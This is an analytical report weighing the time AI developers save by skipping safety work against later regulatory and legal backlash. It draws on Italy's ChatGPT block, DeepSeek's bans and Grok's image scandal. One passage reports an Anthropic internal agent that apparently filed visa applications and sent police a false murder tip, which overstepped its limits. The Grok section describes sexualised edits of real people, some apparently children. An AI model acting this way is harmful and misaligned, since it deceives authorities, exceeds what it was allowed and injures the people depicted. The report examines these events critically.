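# Regulatory and legal backlash as a delayed cost of cutting AI safety corners

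## What is being weighed against what?

Before releasing a large AI model, companies do a good deal of work that does not itself make the model more capable. They test whether it will help people commit crimes, check that they collected the training data lawfully, build filters and age checks, and write the documents that regulators ask for. This takes staff and weeks. A developer that feels rivals close behind can skip, shrink or postpone some of this work, and any of these is a safety shortcut. The weeks or months it saves are the speed gain.

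A regulator may order a product off the market, a court may hear a family's suit over a death, or a legislature may pass a law, and the developer then spends time or money it had not planned to spend. "Backlash" here means official action of this kind that the developer's own conduct provokes.

The time saved by cutting safety corners and the losses from backlash are rarely measured in the same unit. Shortcuts save weeks of development, while backlash mostly leads to lost money, or to lost customers in one country. This makes it hard to judge whether a shortcut is still worthwhile by comparing the time saved with the time lost, weighted by how likely the loss is.

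### The claim and its opponents

Most writers on the subject agree that cutting corners is faster at first. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) assumes that building AGI (AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work) is "faster and easier" without regard for safety. Formal models often make the same assumption. In one by Han and colleagues, which *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites, safe developers have a cost c greater than zero and unsafe developers have a higher speed, so the model is not evidence that the trade-off exists.

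The claim under test is that cutting corners on safety saves an AI developer time in the short run, but that once regulators and courts have responded, the developer ends up later than if it had worked carefully.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, gave an early account of this mechanism in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They argued that customers who can see that a product is dangerous pay less for it or avoid it, that its maker loses reputation, and that an unsafe release can bring lawsuits or burdensome regulation of the industry. A company that expects to deal with the same customers and regulators for years should therefore value safety work. But they did not conclude that these incentives are enough. Safety work will probably cost a company something, they wrote, and the company may never earn it back through higher sales or avoided litigation.

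The argument returned in a more political form in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive called on developers to slow the improvement of their models (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). David Sacks, who was the White House's AI czar until March and still advises President Trump, replied that they were free to slow down, and that product liability and market pressure already gave them reason to be careful (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Sacks also endorsed a post in which Lina Khan, the former chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, wrote that AI companies could face civil and even criminal cases over unsafe technology (凤凰网, 2026, *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头*, a Chinese summary of a Bloomberg interview). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made a similar argument to Congress that month (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves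 rogue-agent blame unclear*).

These claims all hold that the prospect of a lawsuit makes developers more cautious, which could be true even if developers that ignore it still finish first. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* comes closer to addressing speed, since it disputes that dropping safeguards gives developers a lasting lead or faster innovation. It also quotes OpenAI's opposing warning that even modest compliance requirements could slow American progress while development moves to places with less oversight.

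There is some sign that AI developers themselves expect a backlash if a serious accident happens. One participant in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, commented that developers will want to avoid an "AI Three Mile Island", after the 1979 reactor accident in Pennsylvania, because of the public and regulatory backlash. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, October 2026) reported that the companies were already planning for such an event. *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* (Kahn, 2026) adds that the planners at OpenAI and Anthropic thought a large cyberattack was the most likely trigger, and that Curi's article cited no specific sources. If the story is right, executives take backlash seriously, but they may still not expect it to slow them down more than caution would.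 They may think that they can survive it, or that it will hit them whichever company causes the accident.

Opponents of the claim say that backlash comes too late, is too small, or lands in the wrong place.

Askell and colleagues warned that slow, reactive regulation may not cope with AI. They worried most about a sudden jump in capability that put one company years ahead of the next. Liability does little in that case, because a court can punish a company only if the accident leaves a legal system able to enforce the judgment. Regulation can also come too late in more ordinary cases. Amodei wrote in an earlier essay that the first policy steps were at least a year out of step with AI's progress. If leads last only months, a response that is a year late arrives after the developer has used its lead.

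The argument from size is about how much a developer stands to gain. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on scaling AI over five years, and reports that some critics think incentives this large will always outweigh safety. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, explains more exactly why liability can fail to deter. A company cannot pay out more than it owns, so harm beyond that point costs it nothing extra. It may also count on a government rescue or see the race for market share as a matter of survival, and its founders may be overconfident. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, expects these failures to matter most for catastrophes that harm people who are not customers, since customers can at least take their business elsewhere. Talking Points Memo's *AI Frontier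 Labs and the Loving Hand of Product Liability* argues from history that large technology companies have grown for a quarter of a century while other people bore much of the cost.

Askell and colleagues noted that AI companies can relocate fairly easily, so a country with strict rules may lose developers without making any of them safer. Trout adds that a disaster would damage the whole industry's reputation, so careful companies would share the damage with the one that caused it.

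Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, but they do not race to the bottom on safety. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes this to regulatory approval, heavy liability and the loss of reputation, and finds these checks weak or missing in AI. Approval seems to matter most for speed. A drug company that skimps on trials risks rejection and would then have to run them anyway, so the shortcut almost automatically becomes a delay. Most AI developers, by contrast, release first and hear from regulators afterwards. Liability, at least, is growing stricter. Constantin notes that from 9 December 2026 the European Union treats standalone software as a product under strict liability, so producers are liable for harm even if nobody proves negligence. This makes accidents more expensive for developers, but it does not require them to get a regulator's approval before releasing a model.

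### From shortcut to delay

A shortcut delays a developer only if several things happen in sequence. The developer skips some work, and something goes wrong because of it, such as a data leak, a death, or an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on its own) breaking into somebody's computer. A regulator, judge or legislator then acts, and that action forces a remedy on the developer. The remedy takes time away from work on the next model.

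An episode from October 2026 shows that an AI incident can lead to government action without halting the developer's training or singling it out. Anthropic disclosed that one of its internal agents had tried to fill in American visa applications and had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. According to Kahn, the company apparently found this out months later while reviewing its logs. The White House then ordered Anthropic and the other frontier developers to disclose such incidents immediately and to help repair any damage. Kahn calls this the closest the Trump administration had come to imposing a mandate on the labs.

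The chain can also break earlier, because many shortcuts cause no harm, or none that anyone notices. If Anthropic needed months to discover its own agent's conduct, an outside regulator would hardly have been quicker. One general reason, according to Askell and colleagues, is that customers, regulators and even developers lack good ways to measure how safe a complex model is.

After an incident, officials may choose not to act. In September 2026 President Trump dismissed calls for new guardrails and described himself as a sufficient guardrail, according to the Associated Press' *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). Officials who want to act may find that the law does not cover the case. The main American hacking statute requires proof of intent, Stanciuc explains, and intent is hard to attribute to an agent acting alone. It is also unsettled whether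 the model's developer or the firm that deployed the agent should be liable for the harm. Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, told Bloomberg that an agent could commit acts that would be criminal if a person did them, while "no one could be liable under current law". Members of Congress have drafted bills to close this gap.

Even a successful legal or regulatory action may end in a payment too small to matter much to the developer, or in a change to one product that a small team makes without disrupting other work.

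A shortcut leads to a delay only if all four steps between them happen, so the chances of the steps multiply. If each step followed from the one before it half the time, a figure chosen only for illustration, one shortcut in sixteen would end in a delay. A developer that took sixteen independent shortcuts would then have about a 64 percent chance of at least one delay. How long the delay lasts is a separate question, as is the break-even probability, the chance of backlash at which the expected delay equals the speed gain.

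### The forms of backlash

Official action takes eight main forms, and they differ a good deal in what they take from a developer.

- A service block stops people in one country, or one group such as civil servants, from using a product, as happened to ChatGPT in Italy in 2023.
- A compliance order tells the developer to change a product or its handling of data, usually by a deadline.
- A fine takes a sum of money for a breach of the rules.
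- In a private suit, people who say that a product harmed them ask a court for damages, and sometimes for a change to the product.
- In a state suit, an attorney general or other public lawyer sues on the public's behalf.
- A settlement ends a suit by agreement, generally in return for money, promises about future conduct, or both.
- A new law binds every developer within its scope, including those that did nothing to provoke it.
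- The withdrawal of a licence ends a permission that the developer needs in order to operate, which matters more to robotaxi companies than to makers of chatbots.

### Market, money and time

A developer facing regulatory or legal backlash can lose access to a market, lose money and staff attention, or lose time in frontier development, meaning the research, training and computing build-out that produce its next leading model. A developer banned from selling in a large country can still train its next model at the same pace. News coverage tends not to separate these losses, so such a ban can sound like a setback in frontier development.

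A developer's lead is the number of months its development is ahead of its nearest rival's at the frontier, so backlash changes the lead directly only by delaying development. If backlash delays a developer with a three-month lead by two months and does not delay its rival, the lead falls to one month. If it delays both by two months, the lead stays at three. The effect on the lead therefore depends on the relative delay, which is the time the developer loses minus the time its rivals lose to the same backlash.

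Losing money or market access can still delay a company indirectly. Lost sales may mean less computing power next year if investors do not make up the difference. Diverting staff attention may cause delays sooner. *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* cites Facebook, where a legal department of about 2,000 people is 2.5 percent of the workforce but, according to the essay, slows the business by far more than 2.5 percent because everyone else has to coordinate with it. The essay does not measure that slowdown, and it allows that the lawyers may prevent enough trouble to be worth it. It also concerns permanent staff rather than a sudden investigation. Still, the example gives a reason not to estimate the delay from legal costs alone, since a modest case that ties up the people who run the next training project could cause a longer delay than a large fine.

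Backlash aimed at development itself would delay developers directly. In November 2026, four American nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI to stop them from developing advanced systems that, in the plaintiffs' words, "proliferate bioweapons and cyberattacks" (Public Citizen, *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI*, 2026). Such a suit takes up the defendants' lawyers' time, but a court order to stop would set back their frontier development by months.

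The value of a lead is open to dispute. Askell and colleagues concede that latecomers often do better than pioneers, because they can copy the pioneer's research and wait for the rules to settle. Where that holds, a speed gain is worth little even before any backlash. But people in a race may still act as if being behind were a disadvantage. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which players who lagged chose the unsafe option more readily. The game was simplified, and its players were not running AI companies. If the pattern carries over, though, a developer set back by backlash might respond by cutting more corners.

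### What a case has to show

A ban or lawsuit is evidence for the claim only if the developer took a safety shortcut, the shortcut saved time, and the shortcut caused the ban or lawsuit.

Harm from an AI system does not by itself show that the developer cut corners, because careful developers have accidents too. Anthropic's agent sent a false tip to the police, but that alone does not establish that Anthropic had skipped a test that would have caught the behaviour. Under strict liability, even losing in court does not show that a developer neglected anything. Stanciuc reports that a draft bill from Representative Lori Trahan would hold developers responsible for harm even where they took reasonable care.

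Time saved is harder to establish, since developers seldom publish how long a skipped check would have taken. Some checks run alongside other work and would not have delayed the release. Askell and colleagues say in a footnote that their argument holds even if safety work adds to speed, as long as it adds less than other uses of the same resources. A test that exposes a fault early may spare a developer weeks of repair, in which case skipping it would save no time even if regulators never responded.

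Claiming that a safety shortcut led to regulatory or legal action requires evidence, preferably the reasons the regulator or court gave. Officials may act against a product because it is popular, because it is foreign, or because an election is near, and a careful developer in the same position might have faced the same order. The shortcut is responsible only for the part of the delay that careful work would have avoided.

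## What did Italy's 2023 block cost OpenAI?

Italy's order against ChatGPT is unusually well documented. The regulator published its reasons and OpenAI's answers, and a court later summarised the dispute. The dates in these documents give a rough idea of how much time OpenAI saved by launching before it dealt with European privacy law, and how much it then lost.

### Four weeks offline

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free "research preview" to gather feedback. The company had no establishment in the European Union at the time, and it later told the regulator that it had not expected the chatbot to become a major consumer service. It began selling a subscription, ChatGPT Plus, on 1 February 2023.

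On 20 March a bug showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. It could also have exposed subscribers' names, email addresses and the last four digits of their payment cards. OpenAI traced the fault to an open-source library and fixed it the same day. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, counted 440 Italians who may have been affected, according to its fining decision, the *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024).

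Press reports of the bug prompted the Garante to look at the service as a whole. On 30 March it issued an emergency order under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, temporarily restricting OpenAI's handling of personal data about people in Italy. The regulator objected that OpenAI did not properly tell people how it used their data and had no legal basis for training models on it. It also objected that ChatGPT gave false information about people, and that nothing kept out children under 13, the minimum age in OpenAI's own terms. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT reinstated in Italy but OpenAI still under review* (2023), Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company would "of course defer" and stop offering ChatGPT in Italy.

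On 11 April the regulator offered to suspend the order if OpenAI met nine conditions, seven of them by 30 April. ChatGPT returned on 28 April, two days before that deadline, according to Blitz Quotidiano's *ChatGpt è tornata di nuovo disponibile in Italia*. Italians had been without it for about four weeks.

The bug is poor evidence of a shortcut, since a careful company could have used the same library. The missing privacy notice, legal assessment and age check are better evidence, because OpenAI did all of that work after the launch. OpenAI argued that the GDPR began to apply only once Europeans had started using the service. The Garante answered that a company must comply before it handles people's data, whether or not its product succeeds, and called OpenAI's negligence serious. Even if OpenAI was right about the law, it had postponed the work. If it had done the work before the launch,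 the bug might still have drawn the regulator's attention, but there would have been much less to justify an emergency order.

### What OpenAI had to change

| Condition set on 11 April 2023 | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|
| Explain publicly how it uses personal data to train models, including data about people who do not use ChatGPT | Published a new privacy policy and help pages |
| Let people in Italy object to the use of data about them that came from third parties | Put a form online for users across Europe |
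| Let people correct false statements about them, or delete the data if correction is technically impossible | Took requests by email or form, and kept researching correction |
| Show the privacy notice before people register | Added links to the home, login and sign-up pages, and a pop-up for existing users |
| Stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data, and rely on consent or "legitimate interest" | Chose legitimate interest |
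| Let users keep their conversations out of training | Offered an opt-out form |
| Ask users' age before letting them in | Asked new users for a date of birth, and existing users to confirm their age |
| Submit a plan for real age verification by 31 May and have it running by 30 September | Hired Yoti, an outside age-checking company |
| Run an information campaign in the Italian media by 15 May, agreed with the regulator beforehand | Placed an interview and notices in newspapers without agreeing them first |

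Seventeen days after it received the list, and 29 days after the original order, OpenAI reported that it had completed the first seven items. These were mostly text, web forms and a date-of-birth box. Some of this already existed, as users had been able to opt out of training through an online form since February. Even if 20 people had worked on nothing else for those 17 days, which seems generous, the total would be 340 person-days.

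The fifth condition could have been far more expensive. OpenAI told the regulator that over 99 percent of the data for the first stage of training came from public sources such as Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. Getting consent from everyone who appears in such an archive would be impractical. The condition covered only users' data, but a regulator that insisted on consent for all training data would have put the legality of the models themselves in doubt. The Garante instead let OpenAI rely on legitimate interest and did not make it retrain anything. Legitimate interest allows a company to use data without consent if its reasons outweigh the effect on the people concerned.

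The last two items, the age checks and the information campaign, took longer. OpenAI introduced Yoti's age checks only for users in Italy. The checks estimate age from a selfie, read an identity document or test a credit card, and pass on only the result. They were not ready until late September, but the Garante had allowed the service back without them. The Garante also complained that OpenAI had not agreed the content of the information campaign in advance, and it found the later proposals for radio and television too weak to reach the public.

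Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) credits the block with concrete changes to a product that hundreds of millions of people used. That may well be right, but changes that matter a lot to users can be quick for a developer to make.

### Weeks saved and weeks lost

OpenAI and its outside lawyers began documenting the legal basis for training on 11 January 2023 and finished a first draft 44 days later, on 24 February. If OpenAI had held ChatGPT back to do this work and then make the changes it made in April, the launch would have come nine or ten weeks later, in early February 2023. Doing both at once would have cut the delay to about six weeks. Lawyers could also have written the documents while engineers were still building the product, in which case postponing the work saved no time.

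So OpenAI gained between zero and ten weeks everywhere it launched, and lost four weeks in Italy. The Garante concluded that the breaches had given OpenAI a competitive advantage and financial benefits, and treated this as a reason for a higher fine, but did not estimate how large the advantage was.

The block could not have delayed GPT-4, which OpenAI had announced earlier in March. A delay to a later model is harder to rule out. Read literally, the emergency order covered any handling of data about people in Italy, including training, but none of the nine conditions required OpenAI to stop training, which suggests that frontier development went on as before. When OpenAI later challenged the fine, none of its ten grounds of appeal was a delayed model or product, but this is weak evidence because a delay would have had little bearing on whether the fine was lawful.

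The case took up people's time. OpenAI sent the regulator at least ten written submissions between April 2023 and April 2024 and attended a hearing. Most of this was work for lawyers, but some involved people closer to research. Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, gave the newspaper *La Repubblica* an interview as part of the information campaign. The order applied only to OpenAI, so any time the company lost also set it back relative to its competitors.

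### The fine and the court

The investigation continued after ChatGPT came back. The Garante opened formal penalty proceedings on 26 January 2024. On 2 November it fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a six-month information campaign across Italian radio, television, newspapers and the internet. It published the decision on 20 December, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine* (2026).

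Nine million euros of the fine was for the missing legal basis, the poor privacy information and the lack of age checks. Another €5.68 million, more than a third of the total, was for mishandling the 2023 campaign. That part concerned OpenAI's response to the first order and had little to do with what it skipped before the launch. The remaining €320,000 was for failing to report the data breach to the Garante. OpenAI had reported it to the Irish regulator within the legal 72-hour limit and assumed the Garante would hear of it. OpenAI could have closed the case by paying half the fine, but it went to court.

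The appeal depended on an EU rule called the one-stop shop. When a company with an establishment in the Union handles personal data across borders, the regulator in the country of its main establishment leads the case, and other national regulators work through it. A company with no establishment in the Union has no lead regulator, so each country's regulator can act against it separately. OpenAI was in this position when it launched ChatGPT. It incorporated an Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, four days after the bug and six days before the Italian order, and said it had been preparing to do so before the bug appeared. On 15 February 2024 the Irish Data Protection Commission formally recognised the subsidiary as OpenAI's establishment in the EU.

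By then the Italian proceedings were three weeks old. The Garante held that it could still punish breaches that had ended before the Irish recognition, and it sent Ireland only those it considered still under way, such as ChatGPT's inaccurate statements about people. The Tribunale di Roma (2026), Rome's court of first instance, rejected this division. It relied on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, the joint body of Europe's privacy regulators. Under that opinion, if a company gains an establishment in the Union while a case is pending, the case passes to the new lead regulator unless there is already a final decision. The judge found that the Garante had opened its proceedings lawfully in January but should have handed them to Ireland in February. She also objected that the Garante's approach would require a court to examine the breaches before it could tell which regulator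 had the power to examine them.

On 18 March 2026 the judge annulled the whole decision on this ground without considering the other nine, so the court did not decide whether OpenAI had broken privacy law.

Lawyers disagree about what happens next. The law firm ADVANT Nctm, in *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), presumes that the Irish regulator will take up the alleged breaches. Christakis and Monga (2026), in *Establish, Then Escape*, doubt that Ireland has any power over conduct that ended before OpenAI's Irish establishment existed. They warn that the same reasoning could free DeepSeek, a Chinese developer under investigation by several European regulators. If they are right, perhaps no regulator will be able to fine a developer for launching without the privacy work if it opens an office in the European Union before any national case is finished.

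Authorities in Spain, Poland, France and several German states also began investigating ChatGPT in the spring of 2023. As of March 2026, according to Cross-Border Data Forum, the Italian fine was still the only final GDPR decision in Europe about ChatGPT's launch period.

On 21 March 2025 the court suspended payment of the fine until its judgment, on condition that OpenAI supply a bank or insurance guarantee for the full amount, which it did on 22 May. The judgment cancelled the guarantee and left each side to pay its own costs. OpenAI therefore had to pay for the guarantee and for its lawyers, who included Wilson Sonsini and the Italian firm Chiomenti. At an assumed rate of 1 to 2 percent a year, ten months of cover would have cost between €125,000 and €250,000.

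### Effects on Italian programmers and companies

Economists used the sudden block to study how much people had come to depend on ChatGPT. Their results measure losses to Italian users and companies, not to OpenAI, though they are sometimes cited as evidence of what the ban cost.

The best-known figure comes from *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, which Kreitmeir and Raschky finished in 2023 while the block was still in force. They compared programmers in Italy with those in Austria and France before and after the order, using a sample of about 8,200 users of the code-sharing website GitHub. They reported that Italian output fell by around 50 percent in the first two business days and then recovered.

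"Output" here means the chance that a programmer published a finished version of a piece of software on a given day. That chance fell by 1.2 percentage points, from about 2.4 percent, and only among people who listed an employer or other organisation on their profile. Broader measures of the same people's activity, such as the amount of code they submitted, showed no statistically significant change.

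The paper also found that many Italians looked for ways around the block. On the first working day, searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, rose by about 52 points on Google's 100-point scale. Over the week, use of Tor bridges, which are unlisted entry points to an anonymity network, rose by roughly 9 percent. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggested that programmers lost two days mainly because they were busy regaining access to ChatGPT.

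Kreitmeir and Raschky's later paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), replaced this one and reached a different conclusion. It covered 36,358 programmers over the four working days on either side of the order, and added Spain to the comparison countries. It measured whether each person did any productive work on GitHub that day, whereas the earlier paper concentrated on finished releases. Overall, the block made no significant difference, except that Italians closed fewer "issues", the bug reports and small tasks attached to a project.

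The block's effect varied with programmers' experience. Less experienced programmers (those who had joined GitHub in 2017 or later) were about 10 percent more likely to produce something in the first two business days without ChatGPT, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. Experienced programmers produced about as much as before but closed fewer issues. According to the paper, beginners may have worked better without ChatGPT because its code in early 2023 often contained mistakes they could not spot, or because it distracted them.

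The two papers conflict less than their summaries suggest. The first found no significant change in broad activity, and its large percentage came from a rare event in a smaller sample. Results over so few days are also sensitive to method. Without the second paper's correction for differing trends between Italy and the other countries, overall Italian output rises by about one percentage point. With or without that correction, the results don't support the idea that Italian programming halved.

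Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues found larger effects in the stock market. Their paper, *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, compared Italian companies with similar ones elsewhere in Europe. Italian companies whose business was more exposed to generative AI underperformed by about 8.7 percent during the ban, according to a summary by the asset manager Mirova. Analysts in Italy also published fewer forecasts than foreign analysts covering the same companies, and the gap between buying and selling prices for Italian shares widened.

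The 8.7 percent is surprisingly large for a four-week block that people could get around with a VPN. WashU Olin Business School's *A cautionary tale* (2023) presents the study as showing that the ban harmed companies' productivity, but share prices reflect what investors expect, and in April 2023 investors may have feared a long ban or further Italian restrictions. The finding about analysts is more direct, and the study's 2025 version, *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, concentrates on it. Using software that detects AI-written text, it found that Italian analysts used AI less during the ban.

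The rise in VPN searches is probably the most relevant of these findings for OpenAI. People who look for a VPN to keep using a product are likely to come back when it returns, so OpenAI may have lost few customers permanently.

### The loss against OpenAI's size

OpenAI reported revenue of $1.03 billion for 2023, or about €948 million. The fine, which the court cancelled, was 1.58 percent of that, or less than six days' revenue.

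Sales lost during the block were smaller still. The Garante counted 1.8 million monthly users in Italy in March 2023, most of whom probably paid nothing. OpenAI has not reported its Italian revenue separately, but if Italy brought in 3 percent of the total, losing four weeks of it would have cost about $2.4 million. This is probably too high, because OpenAI had been selling subscriptions for only two months when the block began, and other products built on its models, such as the programming assistant GitHub Copilot, stayed available in Italy. Even if OpenAI had paid the fine in full, the fine and the lost sales together would have come to less than 2 percent of its revenue that year.

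The block also didn't stop ChatGPT from growing. By November 2023, OpenAI was reporting about 100 million weekly users worldwide. If all of the 1.8 million Italians had used it every week, they would have been less than 2 percent of those users.

Cross-Border Data Forum argues that pressure from European regulators also helped push OpenAI and other large AI companies to set up European offices, appoint data protection officers and write separate privacy policies for Europe. Over several years, these measures may well cost more than the block did. But OpenAI would have needed most of them even if it had prepared for European law before launching, so only a small part of the expense can count as a penalty for launching without that preparation, and the rest is a cost of operating in Europe that OpenAI had put off.

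## Did national bans slow DeepSeek and xAI?

OpenAI faced one emergency order in one country in 2023. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, later faced restrictions in several countries at once. If blocking a product can slow a developer's next model, the effect should be easier to see in these two cases.

DeepSeek is based in Hangzhou, and a hedge fund run by its founder, Liang Wenfeng, pays for its research. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. R1 performed nearly as well as OpenAI's best public model at a far lower price. A week later DeepSeek's free app was the most downloaded on Apple's US App Store, and regulators began asking questions within days.

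### Four kinds of restriction on DeepSeek

News reports have described all of the following as bans on DeepSeek, but they restricted quite different things.

Italy went furthest. On 28 January 2025 the Garante, the authority that had acted against ChatGPT, asked DeepSeek what personal data it collected, on what legal basis, and whether it stored the data in China. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The Garante called this answer completely insufficient and on 30 January ordered the company to stop handling Italians' data immediately. The app had already disappeared from the Italian app stores, though many people could still open the website. The order had no end date and was still in force at the end of 2025.

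In South Korea, DeepSeek suspended new downloads on 15 February 2025 on the advice of the privacy regulator. People who already had the app could keep using it, and anyone could use the website. DeepSeek admitted it had not paid enough attention to Korean law. In April the regulator reported that the company had sent users' data to firms in China and the United States without consent. DeepSeek had also sent the text of their prompts to Volcano Engine, a cloud company affiliated with ByteDance, TikTok's owner. DeepSeek stopped sending the prompts and rewrote its privacy policy for Korea, and downloads resumed on 28 April, after 72 days.

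Germany's measure was a request. In May 2025, Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, asked DeepSeek to withdraw its app, stop sending Germans' data to China, or show that the data was as safe there as European law requires. DeepSeek did none of these, so on 27 June she reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content. The two companies then had to review the report and decide whether to remove the app.

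The remaining bans cover government devices and have no expiry date. Texas and Taiwan acted at the end of January 2025, Australia on 4 February, New York and Virginia the following week, and the Czech government in July. Taiwan feared that official information would leak to China, and the American governors said they wanted to keep state data away from the Chinese government. Australia cited an unacceptable risk to national security, and the Czech government pointed out that Chinese law can oblige DeepSeek to cooperate with the state. The public in all these places could still use DeepSeek.

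### Careless with data, or distrusted as Chinese?

Only some of these bans count as backlash against a safety shortcut. South Korea's is the clearest example, since DeepSeek could have written a Korean privacy policy and asked for consent before it offered the app there. Italy's order also followed from DeepSeek's own conduct, since a company that had prepared for European law could at least have answered the Garante's questions.

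In January 2025, researchers at the security company Wiz found that DeepSeek had also left a database open to anyone on the internet. It held more than a million log entries, including users' chats and secret access keys. DeepSeek closed the database soon after Wiz reported it. The lapse gave officials another reason to distrust the company, but it was not the stated ground for most of the government bans.

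Those bans would probably have come even if DeepSeek had protected data better. On the day the governor of Texas banned DeepSeek from state devices, he also banned RedNote and Lemon8, two Chinese social media apps that had nothing to do with DeepSeek's handling of data. The Czech objection concerned the powers of the Chinese state, which better security or a clearer privacy notice would not have changed. An American developer with equally poor data protection might have been fined or ordered to improve, but it is unlikely to have been banned on these grounds.

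Germany is an intermediate case. DeepSeek could have met part of Kamp's objection by keeping Germans' data on servers in Europe. It would still have had to show that the Chinese authorities could not demand the data from its staff in China, which paperwork could not guarantee.

Even in South Korea, carelessness probably did not delay DeepSeek more than care would have. A careful company would have put its policy and data transfers in order before opening in Korea, and would have missed some weeks of Korean downloads while it did that work. DeepSeek lost weeks of downloads later, after it had gained Korean users during the excitement over R1, and it kept those users throughout the pause. It is unclear how many weeks the work itself took, because the 72-day pause also included the regulator's investigation.

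### DeepSeek's models after the restrictions

DeepSeek kept up a steady pace, with five model releases in a little over eight months. It published an improved version of V3, its general-purpose model, on 24 March 2025, during the Korean pause. An improved R1 followed on 28 May, V3.1 on 21 August, an experimental V3.2 on 29 September and the finished V3.2 on 1 December.

Reuters reported in February 2025 that DeepSeek hoped to release R2, the expected successor to R1, by early May, but the model did not appear that year. The Information reported in June that Liang was dissatisfied with its performance, and that a shortage of Nvidia chips in China might slow its adoption. In August the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek, encouraged by Chinese officials, had tried to train R2 on Huawei chips but returned to Nvidia's after persistent technical failures. Neither outlet attributed the delay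 to the bans on the app. The chip shortage did result from government action, but the American export controls behind it targeted China's whole AI industry and were unrelated to how DeepSeek treated its users' data.

DeepSeek gave a similar explanation for where it lagged. In its report on V3.2, the company wrote that the model knew less about the world than the leading closed models because DeepSeek had used less computing power to train it.

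Losing app users would hurt DeepSeek less than it would hurt most developers. Its research money came from the hedge fund, so it did not depend on subscriptions. It also published its models' weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, for anyone to download. American cloud companies were offering R1 on their own servers within days of its release, and people who used it there sent no data to China.

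DeepSeek's usage fell behind a rival's in 2025, but this happened in China, where no foreign ban applied. ByteDance's Doubao passed DeepSeek in August to become the country's most popular chatbot app, with about 157 million monthly users to DeepSeek's 143 million, according to the Chinese data company QuestMobile.

### How Grok came to undress people

The case of xAI does not raise the same question of nationality, and its link to neglected safety work is closer. The company makes the chatbot Grok, which is built into the social network X, formerly Twitter. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI and X in February 2026, and the AI business is now called SpaceXSI.

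In late December 2025, X made it easy to alter other people's pictures with Grok. A user could reply to someone's photo, tag the chatbot's account and describe the change, and Grok would post the result publicly. Many users asked it to undress the person in the photo or put her in a bikini or a sexual pose. The people pictured had not consented, and some were children.

The most widely cited count comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that examined a random sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images Grok made between 29 December and 8 January. It estimated that about 3 million of the images were sexualised and that about 23,000 of those appeared to show children (Silverman, 2026, *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*). These figures are extrapolated from the sample, and judging age from an image is difficult, but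 even a large error would leave thousands of images of children. According to The Jerusalem Post, Musk denied knowing of any nude pictures of minors from Grok and put the number at "literally zero".

xAI seems to have done little safety work that would have slowed it down. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026), citing the Washington Post, reports that internal documents indicate the team responsible for preventing major harms from Grok had two or three people for most of 2025. An outside estimate put Grok's monthly users at 83.5 million by the end of that year. Oregon sued xAI in November 2026, alleging that Grok lacked adequate testing before release, filters on requests and results, and outside evaluation.

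xAI's reports to the authorities may also have been poor. Beginning in 2025 the company sent more than 135,000 reports of suspected child exploitation to the American clearing house for them. Fewer than 13,500 were usable at first, according to Oregon's complaint, because the rest lacked information that investigators needed.

The company disputes that it was careless. It told Newsweek that people had made the images by deliberately breaking its rules and bypassing its safeguards. It said its software checks every request before Grok makes an image and every image afterwards, and that it had promptly tightened these protections.

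xAI might have saved one to three weeks by releasing Grok's image editing without first building the restriction it later added. On 14 January, X announced that Grok's account would no longer edit photos of real people to show them in revealing clothing. The announcement came nine days after the British regulator first contacted X and about three weeks after the feature spread. The estimate of one to three weeks is a guess, and probably a low one, because the restriction turned out to have gaps and a proper one would have taken longer. The time saved was on a feature of X, so it would have brought xAI's next model forward only if the same engineers were needed for both.

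Some of what xAI did was not a shortcut in this sense. Grok's image tool had a "Spicy" mode for sexualised clips, and Oregon alleges that the company offered it to stand out from competitors and attract users. Vergnolle writes that Grok's guardrails "were removed, or never built", and names edginess and market value as motives alongside speed. She also cites a Le Monde report that French prosecutors suspect Musk of encouraging the controversy to raise X's value. If the company wanted a product with fewer limits, more time for safety work would not have changed the outcome much.

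### Three blocks in South-East Asia

On 10 January 2026, Indonesia became the first country to block Grok. Its communications ministry described nonconsensual sexual deepfakes as a violation of human rights and dignity. Malaysia followed on 11 January. Its regulator had sent notices to X and xAI and found that their replies relied mainly on users to report abuse and did not address the risks of the tool itself. The Philippines blocked Grok on 16 January, two days after X announced its new restriction, mainly citing child safety.

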